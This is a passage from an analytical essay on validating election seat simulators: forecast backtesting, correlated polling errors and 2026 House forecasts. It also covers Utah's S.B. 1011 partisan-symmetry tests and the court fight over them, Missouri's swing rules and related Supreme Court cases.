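| 27 | 0.2% | 25% |

If a model's intervals capture the result only 80% of the time, its chance of capturing every result doesn't fall below 5% until 14 elections have passed, which takes 28 years in the US House. LogisTiCC's intervals for the median seat captured all 27 results, which is enough to rule out 80% coverage. But a model with 90% coverage would also capture all 27 about 6% of the time.

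*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how long it takes to tell presidential forecasters apart. It compares a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four elections, with a pundit who tosses a coin. After one election, the forecaster is ahead 37.5% of the time, behind 12.5% of the time and tied 50% of the time. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections.

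Probabilities don't speed this up much. Suppose one candidate has an 89% chance of winning each election, and a forecaster knows this. Grimmer and colleagues found that this forecaster would take 28 years to get reliably ahead of a rival who always states 50%, and 2,588 years against one who always states 85%. They assumed that elections never change in character, so the real wait would be longer.

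I think the outlook for seat simulators is better than this, because Grimmer and colleagues mostly score predictions of who won, and vote shares contain much more information. If a model predicts that a party will get 52% of the vote, with a standard deviation of one point, and the party gets 57%, that one election is enough to reject the model. The older normal model of House elections failed in this way. Choosing between two good models still takes a very long time.

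### Hundreds of districts, one election

A House election produces 435 results at once, which looks like a way around the shortage. Grimmer and colleagues show why it mostly isn't. If an analyst checks N districts in each of T elections, the variance of the measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

where σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong call and ρ is the correlation between calls in the same election. More districts shrink the first term but do nothing to the second. If ρ is 0.05, one election with 435 districts is worth about 19 independent tests, and even a million districts would be worth no more than 20. If ρ is 0.1, the 435 districts are worth about 10.

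The errors of 2026 were clearly shared across races. Morris (2026) found in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that Democrats beat their polling averages in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the polls in each race had been independently as likely to miss in one direction as the other, Democrats would have beaten their averages in at least 18 races only about once in 460 tries. They also won every House race that the three main rating groups had called a tossup in mid-September. Even if there were only ten such races, and each was an independent coin toss, Democrats would win them all about once in a thousand tries.

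FiftyPlusOne's builders estimated their model's uncertainty from about 100,000 of its past errors, but those errors came from only about ten elections. They therefore used a fat-tailed Student t distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there were elections, so that the model allows for larger misses than it would if the 100,000 errors were independent.

A conditional backtest gives the simulator the true national vote. This removes the error that every district shares, so each election provides more information about the simulator's accuracy. Errors that affect a whole region or a type of voter remain. If a simulator underestimates the swing among Latino voters, for example, it will be wrong in dozens of districts for the same reason.

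### Checking the "if" statements

A model can forecast elections well and still give absurd answers to the "if" questions that counterfactual simulations address. Elliott Morris, Merlin Heidemanns and Andrew Gelman worked on the *Economist*'s 2020 presidential forecast. In *How to think about extremely unlikely events*, they pointed out that FiveThirtyEight's rival forecast seemed to give Joe Biden about a 50% chance of winning the presidency if he lost California. California was the fourth most Democratic state, so if Biden had lost it, he would almost certainly have lost nearly everywhere.

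Critics thought FiveThirtyEight's model had too little correlation between states. For example, suppose a candidate is forecast to get 64% in a safe state and 52% in a close one, with a standard deviation of six points in each, and then gets only 49% in the safe state. A model with too little correlation would not lower its forecast for the close state enough.

| Correlation between the states | Chance of winning the close state | Chance after getting 49% in the safe state |
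|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 63% | Almost zero |

With a low correlation, the simulator treats the disaster in the safe state as mostly local. The low- and high-correlation versions give the same forecast for the close state, so scoring that forecast can't show which correlation is right.

Morris and colleagues applied the same check to their own model. Biden won Ohio in 13,789 of its 40,000 simulated elections, and he won the presidency in all 13,789. They wondered whether he should have lost some of those. They considered fatter tails, and recommended putting them in the national error instead of in each state's separate error, because a shock big enough to flip California would be unlikely to affect only that state.

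Biden won California and lost Ohio, so neither condition was met and no score could have exposed the problem. Anyone with a file of simulated elections can repeat the check by selecting the runs with an unusual result and looking at the other results in those runs. In a House model, an analyst might select the runs in which Republicans lose a district that Trump carried by 25 points, and see how often they hold districts that he carried by five. The analyst then has to judge whether the answer is believable, because there may be no real election to compare it with.

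### The House forecasts of November 2026

Morris, who built FiftyPlusOne's model, compared eight forecasts and betting markets, which had given the Democrats between an 84% and a 98% chance of winning the House. Their Brier scores ran from under 0.001 for FiftyPlusOne to 0.026 for Decision Desk HQ. But with a single event, the scores only rank the forecasters by how confident they were in the winner. If the Democrats' true chance was 90%, a forecast of 84% would score slightly better on average than one of 98% (0.094 against 0.096), even though it would score worse in nine elections out of ten.

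The seat totals are more informative. Democrats won about 260 seats, and the forecasts were all lower:

- Ebanks and colleagues had a median of 239 in the case where the polls were right.
- Call the Map's *House forecast* (2026) had a median of 235 and an 80% range of 212 to 261.
- A one-person forecast by johnbikis (2026), in *2026 Midterms*, had 233 seats and a range of 222 to 242.
- The Cook Political Report expected a gain of 10 to 20 seats, or about 225 to 235 in all, according to News From The States' *With 2 weeks until midterms, analysts say Dems still on track* (2026).

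Only Call the Map's range reached 260, and only barely. Brookings had argued, from Trump's low approval rating and the seats that earlier presidents' parties lost, that the Democrats were on track to beat the House forecasts. *The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that Democrats won more than a dozen races that no forecaster had predicted they would win. The forecasters' agreement was weak evidence that they were right, because most of them relied on the same polls. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that the polls showed a Democratic wave but understated its size. They had the Democrats about nine points ahead nationally, and the real lead was 13 to 14.

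For counterfactual work, the relevant test is how the models would have done with the right national vote. The early scorecards don't test this, and Ebanks and colleagues promised an evaluation only after every race was decided, but the published numbers allow a rough check. Fisher (2026) notes in *US midterms 2026* that ElectIt and FiftyPlusOne both estimated that the Democrats needed a lead of about four points, or 52% of the two-party vote, to win half the seats. ElectIt's median forecast was 239 Democratic seats with 54.1% of the two-party vote. A straight line through these two estimates adds about ten seats per percentage point, giving 264 seats at 56.5% and 269 at 57%.

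Given the actual national vote, the model predicts roughly four to nine seats too many instead of about 21 too few. Most of the original error therefore came from the polls, and the relationship between votes and seats held up fairly well in one of the largest swings on record. This is encouraging for anyone using such a model to simulate a different national vote.

This is still a crude test. The four-point lead is rounded, and moving it by half a point either way changes the answer by about three seats. We also extended the forecast by hand with a straight line, and the model's own curve may bend. If we start from 239 seats and use the slope of 7.8 seats per point that Kenny and colleagues estimated for the 2022 maps, we get 258 to 262, which is even closer to the result. We can't tell from one election which slope is right, and the difference would matter in a simulation of an even bigger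 landslide. We also can't tell from the seat total whether ElectIt would have picked the right districts.

### Two simulators with the same record

A simulator could pass all six tests and still be wrong about a counterfactual, because the tests use elections that happened, and in those elections several causes usually move together. Suppose that when a party's national support rises by x points, it also recruits better candidates in close districts, and call that improvement z. Its vote in those districts then rises by

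a × x + b × z

If z has always been equal to x, we can estimate only the sum a + b from past elections. Suppose the sum is 2. A simulator with a = 2 and b = 0 and another with a = 1 and b = 1 will both match every past election. They will also predict the next one equally well, as long as good candidates keep running in good years.

If the party's support had risen by three points after the deadline for candidates to enter the race, it would have been too late to recruit anyone, so z would be zero. One simulator would add six points in the close districts and the other three, which could easily be a difference of twenty seats. A hundred more ordinary elections wouldn't help to choose between them, because x and z would rise together in those too.

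A real surge after the deadline, if there has been one, would help the analyst choose, but the analyst would have to assume that it resembled the imagined one. Without one, the choice depends on what people know about how parties recruit and how much a good candidate is worth. Someone who disagrees about that can reject the simulated result without disputing any of the tests.

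## Using simulated results in law and policy

Judges and legislators often have to choose a map by a fixed date, whether or not experts agree on what a simulation shows. In October 2025 Utah's Legislature tried to settle the question in advance by requiring a specific simulation in state law. Mapmakers had to simulate a statewide tie between Republicans and Democrats and check whether each party would win exactly two of Utah's four seats in Congress.

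The dispute began in 2018, when Utah voters passed Proposition 4. It banned maps that "purposefully or unduly" favor a party and required officials to check for this with the best available methods, including "measures of partisan symmetry". The Legislature repealed it in 2020, then drew a map that divided Salt Lake County, where Democratic voters are concentrated, among all four districts. Republicans won every seat in 2022 and 2024. In August 2025 a state judge, Dianna Gibson, ruled that the repeal was unconstitutional and threw out the map. On October 6 the Legislature passed a new map, known as Map C, and S.B. 1011, a law that set the tests for judging the map.

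### The three tests

All the tests in the Utah Legislature's *Redistricting Standards* (2025), the text of S.B. 1011, start from a "partisan index". This is each party's average share of the vote in the last three elections for president, governor, attorney general, treasurer and auditor.

1. **Partisan bias.** The analyst moves every district by the same number of points until the statewide vote is tied, which is uniform swing, and counts the seats. If the number of seats is even, the parties must split them equally.
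2. **Mean-median difference.** The analyst compares a party's statewide share with its share in the median district. (With four districts, this is the average of the middle two.) A gap of more than two points fails.
3. **Ensemble analysis.** The analyst generates at least 4,000 computer-drawn maps, ranks the districts in each from a party's worst to its best, and averages the shares at each rank. The map's distance from these averages is its "ranked marginal deviation":

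RMD = √( Σ (v<sub>r</sub> − a<sub>r</sub>)² / D )

Here v<sub>r</sub> is the party's share in the map's district at rank *r*, a<sub>r</sub> is the average share at that rank, and D is the number of districts. A map fails if its deviation is larger than those of 95% of the computer-drawn maps. The analyst then discards every computer-drawn map that fails the partisan bias test, a step called "culling", and repeats the comparison.

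A map that passed all three tests did not "unduly" favor a party, and courts could consider only the results of those tests when judging favoritism. But a map counted as unduly favorable only if it was asymmetrical *and* failed the mean-median test, so a map that failed just one of those two tests was neither protected nor clearly illegal.

### Two invented maps

Suppose one party averages 62% of the vote across four districts with equal turnout.

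| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger party's share in each district | 45%, 66%, 68%, 69% | 58%, 60%, 64%, 66% |
| Seats it wins | 3 | 4 |
| Shares after subtracting 12 points | 33%, 54%, 56%, 57% | 46%, 48%, 52%, 54% |
| Seats it wins in the tied election | 3 | 2 |
| Partisan bias in its favor | 25 points | 0 |
| Mean-median difference | 5 points | 0 |

The smaller party wins a seat under Map A and none under Map B, yet Map A fails both tests as unfair to that party and Map B gets a perfect score on both.

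This happens because uniform swing doesn't change which districts are above a party's average. When the average moves to 50%, the party wins exactly the districts where it started above its own average. With four districts, the result of the partisan bias test therefore depends on whether exactly two are above average, regardless of who actually wins them. If the smaller party's voters live close together, putting them in one district pulls the larger party's average below its share in the other three, and the map fails.

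The law allowed maps that gave the smaller party a seat. For example, a map where the larger party's shares are 49%, 61%, 66% and 72% passes both tests. But it needs a second district with unusually many of the smaller party's voters and two districts with unusually few, and a mapmaker who ignores politics would rarely draw such a map.

The efficiency gap, which S.B. 1011 left out, gives the opposite result for the two maps. It counts the votes each party "wastes" on losing candidates or on winners who already had a majority. With 100 voters per district, the smaller party wastes 152 votes in Map B and the larger party wastes 48. The difference of 104 is 26% of all 400 votes. In Map A the difference is 1%.

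The ensemble test also flags Map B at first. If the computer-drawn maps average 44%, 66%, 68% and 70%, Map A deviates by 0.7 points and Map B by 8.1. But culling removes most maps like Map A from the comparison group. If most of the remaining maps look like Map B, Map A becomes the outlier and fails.

### The case in court

The Legislature argued that Proposition 4 called for measures of partisan symmetry and that lawmakers had discretion to choose them. It also claimed a compelling interest in making the standard "clear and workable". Its expert Sean Trende, whose recount of the 2026 House election appeared earlier, told the court that he disliked the partisan bias standard but thought Proposition 4 required it. He relied on the 2020 article in which Katz, King and Rosenblatt argued that no other measure captures partisan symmetry.

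The plaintiffs, led by the League of Women Voters of Utah, objected that a tied election was unrealistic there. For 25 years, Republicans had won nearly every statewide race by 20 points or more, so the test had to move each district by at least ten points. The plaintiffs also pointed out that the Legislature had exempted its own districts, although Trende had told lawmakers that the test was more useful for chambers with many seats. One of their experts, Christopher Warshaw of Georgetown University, found that the state's legislative maps would fail the test.

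Jowei Chen, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, drew 10,000 maps that followed Proposition 4's rules without using political data. Only 11 passed the partisan bias test. Gibson (2025), in *Ruling and Order*, also reports the test's results for maps that other researchers had drawn.

| Set of computer-drawn maps | With a Democratic district: share that pass | Without one: share that pass |
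|---|---|---|
| Chen | 5 of 9,993 (0.05%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| ALARM, a Harvard-based project | 130 of 2,724 (5%) | 3,037 of 3,277 (93%) |
| Trende's base set | 6,734 of 60,399 (11%) | 34,143 of 39,601 (86%) |

Chen called the test "essentially just a filter" for whether a map had a Democratic district. The pattern holds in all three sets, including the one the Legislature's own expert made, so accepting it doesn't require trusting Chen's program.

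The sets of maps differ, though, in how often they include a Democratic district. One appears in 99.9% of Chen's maps, 60% of Trende's and only 45% of ALARM's. All of the sets cover the same state and the same voters, so the differences come from the rules that each researcher gave the computer.

Gibson trusted only Chen's set of maps. ALARM had followed the rules of the 2020 law that the court had struck down. Trende's program ignored the boundaries of five counties, including Salt Lake, and nearly half of the maps in his base set had a district in disconnected pieces. Michael Barber, another expert for the Legislature, wrote that his program minimized county splits, but it did not treat Salt Lake County as a county. Barber's 50,000 maps included only 14,668 different ones. Some repetition is normal, because these programs copy maps that carry more weight, but one map appeared 113 times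 in a row.

Every map in Chen's set split only three counties, the minimum, and Trende thought the maps were "too compact for what real people were thinking". Proposition 4 required mapmakers to follow its rules "to the greatest extent practicable", which supports a strict reading. A looser reading would allow more maps without a Democratic district.

The case against Map C is stronger because the map was an outlier in two comparison groups. Republicans had 56.1% of the vote in its least Republican district, more than in the least Republican district of 99.97% of Chen's maps. Chen then kept only Trende's maps with four or fewer county splits, and Map C was an outlier among those too.

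On November 10, 2025, Judge Gibson blocked S.B. 1011 and Map C. She found that the law probably violated Utahns' constitutional right to reform their government by initiative, because it turned a ban on partisan favoritism into a requirement. Trende had also drawn Map C with partisan data on the screen, which Proposition 4 prohibits. The order put in place the plaintiffs' Map 1, a slightly adjusted map from Chen's set with one district where Republicans had about 43%.

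The order is a preliminary injunction about four congressional districts in one lopsided state. It doesn't hold that partisan bias is a bad measure everywhere.

The Legislature's appeals have failed so far. The judge refused to pause the ruling and noted that nobody had appealed by December 4, according to Democracy Docket's *Utah Judge Rejects GOP Bid to Block Fairer Map for 2026 Elections*. KSL's *Judge paves way for Legislature to appeal redistricting ruling* reports that the judge then allowed an appeal over the older maps to go forward. The state supreme court rejected the Legislature's appeal on February 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Supreme Court Rejects GOP Bid to Halt New Congressional Map* (2026). Kiowa County Press' *Utah Supreme Court rejects Legislature's redistricting appeal* reports that the court lacked jurisdiction, so the justices did not decide whether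 the tests were sound.

### Then Utah nearly tied

Gibson described a tied statewide election as "a condition that simply does not occur in Utah". But a year later, Republican House candidates led Democrats statewide by less than half a percentage point, as Alberty (2026) reports in *Utah's congressional vote totals swung farther left than any other state*. Larsen (2026), in *All but 2 small towns in Utah swung toward Democrats*, shows that the shift toward Democrats reached almost every part of the state.

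Utah's congressional election was an unplanned test of the counterfactual in S.B. 1011. *Utah will again have a Democrat in Congress* (Gehrke, 2026) reported that Democrat Ben McAdams easily won the new Democratic-leaning district, the only one of the four that the party carried. Two articles retallied the same votes to show what other maps would have produced. *Utah Republicans' least favorite judge may have saved them a House seat* (Schott, 2026) used the Legislature's alternative map, and *How the blue wave would have hit Utah's old congressional map* (Schott, 2026) used the 2021 map.

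| Map | Partisan bias test | Democratic seats in an ordinary year | Democratic seats with the 2026 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature's map | Pass | 0 | 2 |
| 2021 map | Pass | 0 | 2 |
| Court's Map 1 | Fail | 1 | 1 |

Uniform swing got the number of seats right for all three maps, even though the tie was at least ten points from the elections in the index. This is good evidence for the method, though luck played some part. All four districts on the 2021 map were within three points, so small local differences could have given Democrats anywhere from zero to four seats. Trende's statewide swing had suggested that Republicans might have lost three of those seats.

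Uniform swing also doesn't describe how the vote moved. According to Alberty, Republican votes fell from nearly 671,000 in 2022 to about 478,000, while Democratic votes rose from 342,000 to almost 474,000. Some voters must have changed sides or stayed home, but the totals don't show how many did each.

The near-tie shows that the judge was too confident about what could happen in Utah, but it doesn't justify S.B. 1011. The law's test used a map's result in a tied election, however rare ties are. Suppose Utah ties in one election out of ten and is safely Republican in the other nine. Democrats would then win an average of 0.2 seats per election on the Legislature's map and one seat on Map 1. The two maps would give Democrats the same average only if half of all elections were ties.

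### Is the measure wrong, or only its use?

Daryl DeFord, Moon Duchin and colleagues had described the problem five years before Utah's law, in *Implementing partisan symmetry*. They showed that scores based on uniform swing reduce to simple arithmetic on the district shares, and that in Utah this arithmetic gives better scores to maps that shut Democrats out, which scholars call the "Utah paradox". They also found problems in Texas and North Carolina, and advised against relying on such scores in redistricting anywhere.

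Katz, King and Rosenblatt replied in *The Essential Role of Statistical Inference in Evaluating Electoral Systems* (2023) that a score calculated from one set of votes describes only those votes. They define partisan bias as a property of the electoral system, which an analyst has to estimate with a statistical model and report with its uncertainty. They also objected that their critics were looking for a single bright-line rule, which scholars and courts seldom use.

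On the invented maps, suppose each district varies independently around its tied-election share with a standard deviation of four points. The larger party then wins an average of 2.7 seats on Map A, so the bias falls from 25 points to about 18. Map B's average is still exactly two seats, but the parties split the seats evenly in only 48% of simulated elections. A law that requires an even split in a single calculation is therefore far too precise, because even an unbiased map can miss an even split more than half the time.

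But Map A still looks biased and Map B still looks fair. Accounting for uncertainty about how voters would move in a 12-point swing would widen the range around both estimates, perhaps until an analyst couldn't tell the maps apart. Map A would then no longer fail the test, but the test still wouldn't show that Map B leaves 38% of voters without a seat.

The test correctly predicts that the smaller party would win only one of four seats if the parties tied on Map A. But it is a mistake to treat this as the main harm to a party that almost never ties. Statistical inference can't correct that mistake, because it only improves the estimate of what would happen in a tie.

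Katz, who testified for the Legislature, accepted most of this under cross-examination. He stood by an earlier statement that the promise of symmetry "seems empty" to a party with no prospect of a majority. For that situation, he and his co-authors had proposed an alternative model that protects minority parties. Gibson also quotes the 2023 reply, which concedes that treating one state's congressional districts as a whole legislature "is not reasonable". A party that wins two of Utah's four seats doesn't control anything. Katz also said he wouldn't call a map a gerrymander based on one or two sharp cutoffs.

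Both sides reject Utah's use of the partisan bias measure, but they still disagree about using it in competitive states. There the objection about unrealistic ties mostly disappears, and the case for using the measure is much stronger, provided it is reported with its uncertainty and alongside other evidence.

### Missouri's five points

Missouri's 2018 constitutional amendment, which covered state legislative districts, avoided Utah's problem. It required testing maps with uniform swings of up to five points toward each party and keeping the efficiency gap as close to zero as practicable in each simulated election.

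In a state where one party averages 62% of the vote, these swings cover elections from 57% to 67%, so they never include a tie. Map B's efficiency gap is 36% when that party wins 57% of the vote and 16% when it wins 67%. Map A's is 11% at 57% and 1% at 62%. A Missouri-style rule would therefore favor Map A, which gives the smaller party a seat.

Nobody drew a map under the 2018 version. In November 2020, before the new census figures arrived, voters narrowly approved a replacement that the Legislature had put on the ballot. It abolished the post of nonpartisan state demographer, who would have drawn the first maps, and ranked partisan fairness below rules such as compactness. It kept the five-point swings, but a map now passes if its efficiency gap stays within 15% in each simulated election, a test Map B would still fail.

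The efficiency gap is zero when a party wins every seat with exactly 75% of the vote. Above 75%, the sweep is unfair to the winners according to the formula. Missouri and Utah are both below that level, but a rule based on the gap would break down in a more lopsided place.

### The Supreme Court on hypothetical results

In LULAC v. Perry (2006), a challenge to a Texas map, King, Katz and other scholars urged the US Supreme Court to consider partisan symmetry. Justice Kennedy, whose wariness about a "hypothetical state of affairs" came up earlier, concluded that asymmetry "alone is not a reliable measure of unconstitutional partisanship", but he did not rule out using symmetry alongside other evidence. The Court repeated his concern in Gill v. Whitford (2018), and Gibson cites both.

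In Rucho v. Common Cause (2019), the Supreme Court closed federal courts to claims of partisan gerrymandering but noted that state laws could still provide standards for state judges. So the main arguments about partisan simulations now take place in state courts, in cases like Utah's.

Map ensembles avoid part of Kennedy's objection because they keep the actual votes and change only the district lines. The justices have been cautious about them too, mostly in cases about race. In Allen v. Milligan (2023), Alabama wanted its map judged against computer-drawn maps that ignored race. Chief Justice Roberts declined to make courts judge "a contest of computers" with no reliable way to determine the winner. In Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP (2024), the majority discounted an expert's simulated maps because the program was not set to seek the Republican advantage that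 the state said it wanted.

Louisiana v. Callais (2026), which weakened the Voting Rights Act, restricts the example maps that challengers draw to show that a fairer plan was possible. Challengers can't use race to draw them, and the maps must achieve the state's legitimate aims, including its political ones.

In each case the comparison maps have to be drawn to meet the goals that the law allows. Federal law lets a state seek partisan advantage, so an ensemble drawn without regard to politics can't show that race explains a map. Utah's Proposition 4 bans partisan advantage, so an ensemble drawn without regard to politics was the right comparison there.

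### What to ask for

An official who only wants to show that something could happen needs much less evidence than a judge who is about to strike down a district map.

| Evidence | Illustrating a possibility | Comparing options | Deciding a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated change | What changes and what stays fixed | The same change for every option | Also how often the state comes near it |
| Code and data | Source of the baseline | Public | Public, or open to every side's experts |
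| Held-out tests | Optional | Conditional backtests on ordinary swings | Conditional backtests on swings as large as the one in dispute |
| Intervals | A rough range | A range for the difference between options | A range for the number that the legal rule depends on |
| Sensitivity range | One alternative assumption | Whether the ranking changes | The smallest change that reverses the verdict |
| Independent replication | Optional | Someone else runs the code | Someone else rebuilds the simulation from its written description |

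The stated change should come with results for the elections a state normally has. Here are the larger party's seats on the two invented maps.

| Its average share | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 3 | 4 |
| 60% | 3 | 4 |
| 55% | 3 | 4 |
| 53% | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 |

The whole table shows that Map B is worse for the smaller party unless the state is nearly tied, so a legislator who reads it can ask how often that happens. A legislator who saw only the bottom row would choose Map B as the fairer one.

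Open code mattered in Utah because the written reports were wrong or incomplete. Chen found the disconnected districts, the repeated maps and the missing county by examining the other experts' files. His program is not public, but he gave it to the other side, which found no errors. Sharing code this way is enough for a trial, but voters who want to check a legislature's work would need the code to be public.

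Before 2026, Utah had no recent election near a tie, so held-out tests there could cover only small swings. An analyst could have tested large swings using elections in other states. Analysts can now use the 2026 result to run a test in Utah.

An official comparing two maps should test both on the same simulated elections. Because a statewide swing affects both maps, much of the uncertainty cancels, and the range for the difference can be narrower than the range for either map. Even if the maps' separate ranges overlap, the maps may perform differently.

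Sensitivity checks need to cover choices that seem minor, such as which past elections to include. Warshaw put Map C's efficiency gap at 11.7% in the Republicans' favor. He included the 2022 Senate race and counted votes for the main challenger, the independent Evan McMullin, as Democratic. Barber left that race out and got 18.06%. The map favors the Republicans by either figure, but only Barber's would exceed a 15% legal cutoff.

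Replication is most useful when it gives a different result. Researchers simulated sets of Utah maps, and the share of maps with a Democratic district ranged from 45% to 99.9% across the sets. An official who saw only one set would have had no reason to doubt it. The next step is to find out which written rule explains the gap, because a court can decide what a rule means. If the verdict still changes between settings that the law allows, the simulation can't be used to decide the case, and the judge has to rely on other evidence and on which side has the burden of proof.
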